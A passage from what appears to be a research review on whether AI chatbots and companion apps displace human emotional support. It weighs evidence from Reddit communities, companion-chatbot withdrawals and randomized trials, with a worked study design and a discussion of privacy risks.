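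Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, followed the same community until November 2025. Out of 137,154 posts, 2,253 were about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support, and 2,926 were about feeling attached to it. Both kinds of post became more common after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a more conversational model, in May 2024. The researchers' method could only assign a change to one of twelve release dates, so it does not show that the rise began exactly then. They also note that other features, such as ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, arrived at about the same time.

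If emotional use did grow sharply in 2024, the six months after ChatGPT's release were too early to show much displacement in grief and crisis communities. Ibrahim and Zaki's later comparison, of 2021 and 2022 with 2024 and 2025, covers the right period but is just as hard to interpret. Posts in the emotional-support communities rose by 10% relative to the hobby communities, but the same comparison three years earlier, before ChatGPT, showed a larger rise. Subtracting that earlier rise gives a fall of 9%, again with no margin of error.

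AI may also have written some of the later posts. Ibrahim and Zaki's detector suggests that the share of AI-written posts grew by 3 to 5 percentage points more in the emotional-support communities than in the hobby ones. Removing those posts would reduce the 10% rise to 5–7%, or increase the 9% fall to 11–13%.

### Why these posts cannot show how many people stopped

The number of posts about a use of ChatGPT is a poor guide to how many people use it that way. Dai and colleagues point out that people post about what seems new or stirs strong feelings. Posts about programming became less common in r/ChatGPT, probably because programmers no longer found it remarkable that a chatbot could code. Emotional use is overrepresented in posts. OpenAI's research put companionship and social or emotional issues at only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. But when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least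 30% of the complaints in r/ChatGPT over the next week involved emotional support or attachment.

People who are satisfied with a chatbot may never mention it on Reddit. In a hypothetical example, two grief communities each have 1,000 regular posters. In the first, 200 members try ChatGPT. It gives 150 of them all the comfort they need, so they stop posting, and the other 50 return to say that it disappointed them. In the second, only 50 members try ChatGPT, and all of them return to say that it disappointed them. A researcher who collected posts about AI would find 50 complaints in each community, although only the first had lost members to ChatGPT.

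Self-selection may help explain why people in mental health communities seem less impressed by AI than people on r/ChatGPT. Those who still post in a mental health community have not given up on human support there, while r/ChatGPT attracts people who already like the chatbot. The two groups could give opposite accounts of AI even if most people in distress had the same experience of it.

Surveys can reach people who no longer post, but they need to include questions about what those people did before. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 16% of participants said AI was the only support they used, and most of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Some may have given up a forum or a friend for the chatbot, while others may have had nobody to begin with. The researchers say they can't distinguish between these possibilities using either their survey or the Reddit posts they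 studied.

Following individual accounts would show who had stopped posting, but not why. Someone may leave r/widowers because they now talk to a chatbot instead, or because, two years after the funeral, they no longer need to talk about their loss every week.

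## What these methods could show about friends, family and other support networks

Most support passes in private between people who already know each other, so even a perfect record of who left an online community would miss most of it. Suppose a woman whose mother has died calls her sister every evening. If she starts telling ChatGPT about her day and calls only on Sundays, she loses much of her human support, but the number of posts on Reddit stays the same. This may be common, since the people surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues most often chose AI to avoid burdening or worrying someone.

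Post counts could even rise when chatbots displace support between friends. People whose friends have started confiding in chatbots may hear from them less, feel lonelier and post in r/lonely more often.

A forum can also weaken as a support network while its post count holds steady. Suppose a grief community receives 100 posts a month in both 2022 and 2025. In 2022, 90 of them get a reply, often from someone who has written to the same person before. In 2025, only 60 get a reply, and all the replies come from strangers.

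### Measuring ties between members

Researchers could detect this change in the records they already use if they counted replies and noted who wrote to whom.

| Outcome | How to calculate it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Replies given and received | Replies each member writes to other people, and replies each post gets from other people | Bots and machine-written replies |
| Share of posts unanswered | Posts with no reply from another person within a week, divided by all posts | Moderators who remove posts before anyone can reply |
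| Repeated contact | Pairs of members who exchange replies on at least two occasions | Busy forums, where more pairs meet twice by chance |
| Askers who become helpers | People who reply to someone else's request within six months of their own first request, divided by all first-time askers | Recent askers, who have not yet had six months |

Researchers who count repeated contact between the same two people need to correct for chance. Suppose a community's members could form 100,000 different pairs, and 1,000 replies fall among those pairs at random. About five pairs would meet twice. With 500 replies, the average would be 1.25. Halving the number of replies therefore removes about three quarters of the chance repeat meetings, even if no friendship has ended. Researchers can shuffle the names on each week's replies, count the repeated pairs that result, and subtract that count from the actual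 one.

The share of askers who become helpers could reveal a loss years before post counts do. Someone who joins r/stopdrinking in their first week without alcohol may be encouraging newcomers a year later. If people in their first week talk to a chatbot instead, the community keeps its current helpers but gains fewer new ones.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, measured something close to the first outcome in the table. They followed 1,984 people who used Replika, an app that offers a chatbot as a friend or partner, for a year before and a year after their first post in a Replika community. For each person, they divided the number of replies the person wrote to other people's posts by the number of posts the person started. They compared the change in this ratio with the change in three other groups: people who discussed general chatbots such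 as ChatGPT, people who discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and ordinary Reddit users with randomly assigned placebo dates.

The ratio fell relative to the first two groups but showed no clear change relative to ordinary users. The results for posting frequency conflict even more. Replika users' posting fell relative to that of people who discussed chatbots, but rose relative to that of people who discussed voice assistants. The study therefore does not show whether Replika users withdrew from other people on Reddit.

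Language that a classifier associates with loneliness increased relative to all three comparison groups. But people choose when to join a Replika community, and some may join after a breakup or a death. The researchers also selected people who wrote phrases such as "my Replika" in or after January 2023, a month before the company removed a popular feature. Some probably started posting because the removal upset them.

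### When people lose a chatbot

Studying withdrawals of companion chatbots avoids part of this problem, because users do not choose when they lose access. These withdrawals resemble Italy's block of ChatGPT, except that many of the people affected had relied on the chatbot for company. If the chatbot had displaced contact with people, some of that contact should return after it is withdrawn.

Losing a chatbot companion gives people a new reason to seek comfort, so they may talk to others more than before even if the chatbot had never displaced anyone. Researchers would need to leave out conversations about the loss and check whether contact with others stayed higher after the shock had passed.

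In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the standard model in ChatGPT. After protests, it temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, then announced that developers would lose access in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Users had a chatbot throughout, so the event changed how the chatbot talked to them rather than their access to AI. The users most attached to GPT-4o were probably also the most willing to pay, and so the most likely to get it back.

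Many of the people who protested the replacement of GPT-4o had not lost a companion. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found that 402 of 1,482 protest posts (27%) expressed attachment to the model. Others complained that it had been better for their work. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the replacement as a natural experiment and reports that 78% of posts in Japanese described some attachment, compared with 38% of those in English. If Japanese-speaking users were more attached, researchers could use language as a measure of exposure to the loss, but people who post about a loss may not be typical users.

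Character.AI, which lets users talk to millions of invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then banned them completely from 25 November. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) reports that some users felt age restrictions on companion apps had taken away something that helped them cope, so the ban could plausibly have led some teenagers to turn back to other people.

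The ban would still be hard to study. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that young people could easily sign up with a false age, and they could also move to another app. The month of warning gave them time to do so. The ban began two days before Thanksgiving, when American teenagers see more of their families anyway. On 10 December, Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on several social networks, including Reddit.

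*What Parents Can See* (2026) counts almost 2.5 million posts in r/teenagers and 213,000 in r/TeenagersButBetter, which is plenty to analyse. But these are only two communities, so comparing them with adult communities would have the same weakness as studying Stack Overflow alone.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In December it said that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval. It also said that the service would keep running, but that under-18s' accounts would not move to the new owner. The sale has not yet removed anything for adults. Some may leave because they do not want a new owner to hold their chats, but a researcher could not count that as a loss of access. If the new owner later closes the service, users will have had months to find a replacement.

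On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay worldwide. On 24 March it offered the feature again to anyone who had signed up before February (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*). Comparing Italians with other Europeans would not work well, because the removal affected both. De Freitas and colleagues used the removal to study whether users felt their companion had become someone else, and how the change affected their mental health.

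In *Disrupted Companionship*, the broadest study of such events, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 cases in which a company changed or withdrew an AI companion, including all of the events above except the sale. For 19 of them, they ran an interrupted time series on posts and comments in the relevant Reddit communities, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used r/movies, r/mentalhealth and r/alexa to account for other changes in mood on Reddit.

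At an average event, the odds that a post or comment expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, though the interval for the second figure includes the possibility of no change. These increases are modest. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. Loneliness did not clearly change on average, but it rose more when users lost something central to the relationship and when the company did not help with the transition, for example by letting them export old chats.

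Do and colleagues chose events in a way that makes a rise in distress more likely. Unless users had lost a companion completely, the researchers included a change only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction. They acknowledge that this may favour controversial events. Upset people may also post more, which would raise the average distress in a community even if no individual felt worse. A classifier that relies on words and short phrases may also label some posts that mourn a chatbot's "death" as suicidal.

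Do and colleagues did not measure whether people talked to one another more after losing a chatbot, and neither did the studies of single events. Do and colleagues' data could give a first answer for Reddit, since its comments include members' replies to one another.

### A worked design

Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in early February 2023 is the most promising of these events because it came without warning and the company reversed it for many users on 24 March. If Replika had displaced human contact, users' contact with other people should have risen after the removal and fallen after the reversal.

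The most private way to test this would be to count replies in whole communities, but that would need too many of them. With 26 treated communities, Ibrahim and Zaki calculated that they could reliably detect a fall of about 14%, or 0.1508 log points. A change of 5% is only 0.0513 log points. Because precision improves with the square root of the number of communities, the sample would have to grow by a factor of

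(0.1508 / 0.0513)² ≈ 8.6

That means about 225 treated communities instead of 26 and about 780 comparison communities instead of 90. Adding only treated communities would not be enough, because random variation among the 90 comparison communities could by itself hide a 5% change.

Ibrahim and Zaki found only 29 emotional-support communities that were large and old enough to include. Even in these, Replika users are probably a small minority. If they wrote 2% of a community's replies and then began writing 50% more, the community's total would rise by 1%. Researchers would therefore have to follow individual people.

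The treated group would be people who posted in a Replika community between August 2022 and January 2023. Ending the selection in January keeps out people who joined because the removal upset them. The comparison group would be people who posted about voice assistants in the same months and were equally active elsewhere on Reddit. Users of rival companion apps might resemble Replika users more closely, but some people who left Replika probably joined those apps, so the removal would have affected the comparison group too.

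The outcome would be whether a person had exchanged replies with at least one other person in a six-week period. Researchers would count only conversations outside communities about AI, to leave out most of the discussion of the removal itself. They would compare the six weeks up to 3 February with the six weeks from 10 February to 24 March, skipping the week between because it is unclear exactly when each user lost the feature. They would then calculate the difference-in-differences in the share of people who had exchanged replies.

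The two periods and the gap between them together last 13 weeks, so four placebo dates fit into a year without overlapping. Researchers could use 15 dates, in February, May, August and November from 2019 to 2022, leaving out November 2022 because of ChatGPT's release. Four fall in early February, so their "before" periods include Christmas and their "after" periods include Valentine's Day. In 2020, the "after" period also includes the first lockdowns. At each date, researchers should choose both groups again by the same rule, so that the placebo estimates include any regression to the mean.

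If the removal had no effect, its estimate would have a one in 16 chance of being larger than all 15 placebo estimates. That is close to the usual standard of one in 20. A fall after 24 March would make chance a much less likely explanation.

Sample size is the main obstacle. Suppose 40% of people exchange replies in an ordinary six weeks. By the next period, 12% of the whole group have started and another 12% have stopped. The standard deviation of the change is then √0.24, or 0.49. With 1,000 treated people and 4,000 in the comparison group, the smallest effect that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting is

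2.8 × 0.49 × √(1/1,000 + 1/4,000) ≈ 0.049

This is a rise from 40% to about 45%. Detecting a rise to 42% would take nearly six times as many people, or about 5,900 Replika users. Yuan and colleagues identified only 3,451 users from two years of posts.

A clear rise in Reddit activity in February, followed by a fall in March, would be good evidence that Replika had been replacing conversations with people there. The lack of a rise would be much weaker evidence that it had not, because users could still talk to Replika as a friend after the removal, and some may have moved to another app. The data also would not include any extra calls to friends.

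### The privacy cost of following individuals

A study like this requires a file of everything thousands of people have written on Reddit. Yuan and colleagues collected two years of posts for each Replika user and for tens of thousands of people in the comparison groups. They replaced usernames with numbers, removed identifying details and paraphrased the posts they quoted.

These steps reduce the risk but cannot remove it. Someone may mention their town in one community, their job in another and a suicide attempt in a third, and together these posts might identify them even though none does alone. Searching for a post's original wording can also lead to the account. Measuring repeated contact adds a record of who confided in whom, including among people who never used a companion chatbot.

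Ibrahim and Zaki went much further to protect people. They never requested authors' names, and no one on the team read the posts. After scoring a text for signs of machine writing, they kept only its score, length, month, community and type of community. Do and colleagues worked with daily totals for each community, and they accept that people who write about grief or a crisis, even in public, may not expect researchers to analyse their words.

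The outcomes in the table differ in how much they reveal about individual users. To calculate the share of posts that go unanswered, a program only has to check that the person replying is not the person who posted. To measure repeated contact or the share of askers who become helpers, it has to recognise the same account over months. A platform could do this on its own computers, delete the links between accounts and give researchers only community totals, leaving out any total based on a handful of people.

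For r/SuicideWatch and communities for abuse survivors, even this may be too risky, because one mistake could expose someone to an abuser. Leaving these communities out would protect their members, but the study would miss some of the people for whom losing human support is most dangerous. A study of Character.AI's age limits would have a further problem, because it would have to pick out children's accounts.

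### Trials and surveys of contact with people

Researchers can avoid much of this risk by asking volunteers, who can also report the phone calls and dinners that no platform records. They can also randomly assign some of the volunteers to use a chatbot.

The best-known trial, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, could not test displacement because every participant used ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. The researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

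People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the trial, even after adjusting for their starting levels of both. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone whose friend moved away in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and seen people less, without either change causing the other. Average use was also only 5.3 minutes a day.

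*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested displacement much better by taking AI away. The study randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

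| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| In-person contact | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58 |

The effect on loneliness is small. If scores followed a bell curve, a random person from the 14-day group would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The gap in time spent socialising widened over the two weeks, so a longer trial might have found larger effects.

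About 84% of these people had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, so they had not been using it as a companion. When Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI. Some had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. Studies of online communities classify such requests as informational support. A chatbot can supply a recipe, but a person who asks a relative for one also has a conversation with them.

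Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks earned a bonus of $80 instead of $5.71. Some may have reported the improvement they thought the researchers wanted. Dropout may also have biased the results, since 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. If mostly people with busy social lives left the one-day group, those who stayed would be lonelier on average than the original group, and giving up AI would seem more helpful than it was. The results were similar when the researchers gave more weight to participants who resembled those who had dropped out.

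About 19% of the 14-day group who completed the final survey had used AI during the ban, which probably makes the estimates too low. The trial also left out anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the people who depended on it most.

Two further results are hard to interpret. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but no more among those who used it for more time each day. If AI mainly took up hours that people would otherwise spend with friends, loneliness should have fallen most among heavy users. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. The difference in loneliness was still 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after the trial. The 14-day group said they were still using AI less, but ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference in use between the groups.

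A trial of this kind changes one person's access to AI but not their friends' or family's. A participant may start asking a brother for advice, but the brother can still ask ChatGPT instead of the participant. If AI has reduced contact on both sides, the trial would detect only part of the loss. A nationwide ban would affect both people, so natural experiments could still provide evidence that this trial cannot.

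Repeated surveys cover longer periods but give weaker evidence of cause. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (standardised coefficient −0.17), and those who spent more time with others reported higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying these coefficients implies that someone whose use was one standard deviation more intensive would have well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower through spending less time with others.

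The survey cannot show whether chatbot use or less time with people came first, because the researchers measured both at the same time. They adjusted for earlier well-being and chatbot use, but apparently not for time spent with others a year before. People who had lost touch with friends and then turned to Character.AI would produce the same pattern. The 63% who did not answer the second survey may also have differed from those who did.

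A trial like Zhao and colleagues' with people who talk to a companion app every day would help settle the direction. With everyone's consent, researchers could also ask a friend or relative of each participant how often the two had spoken. That would check participants' own reports and show whether any extra contact was with people close to them.
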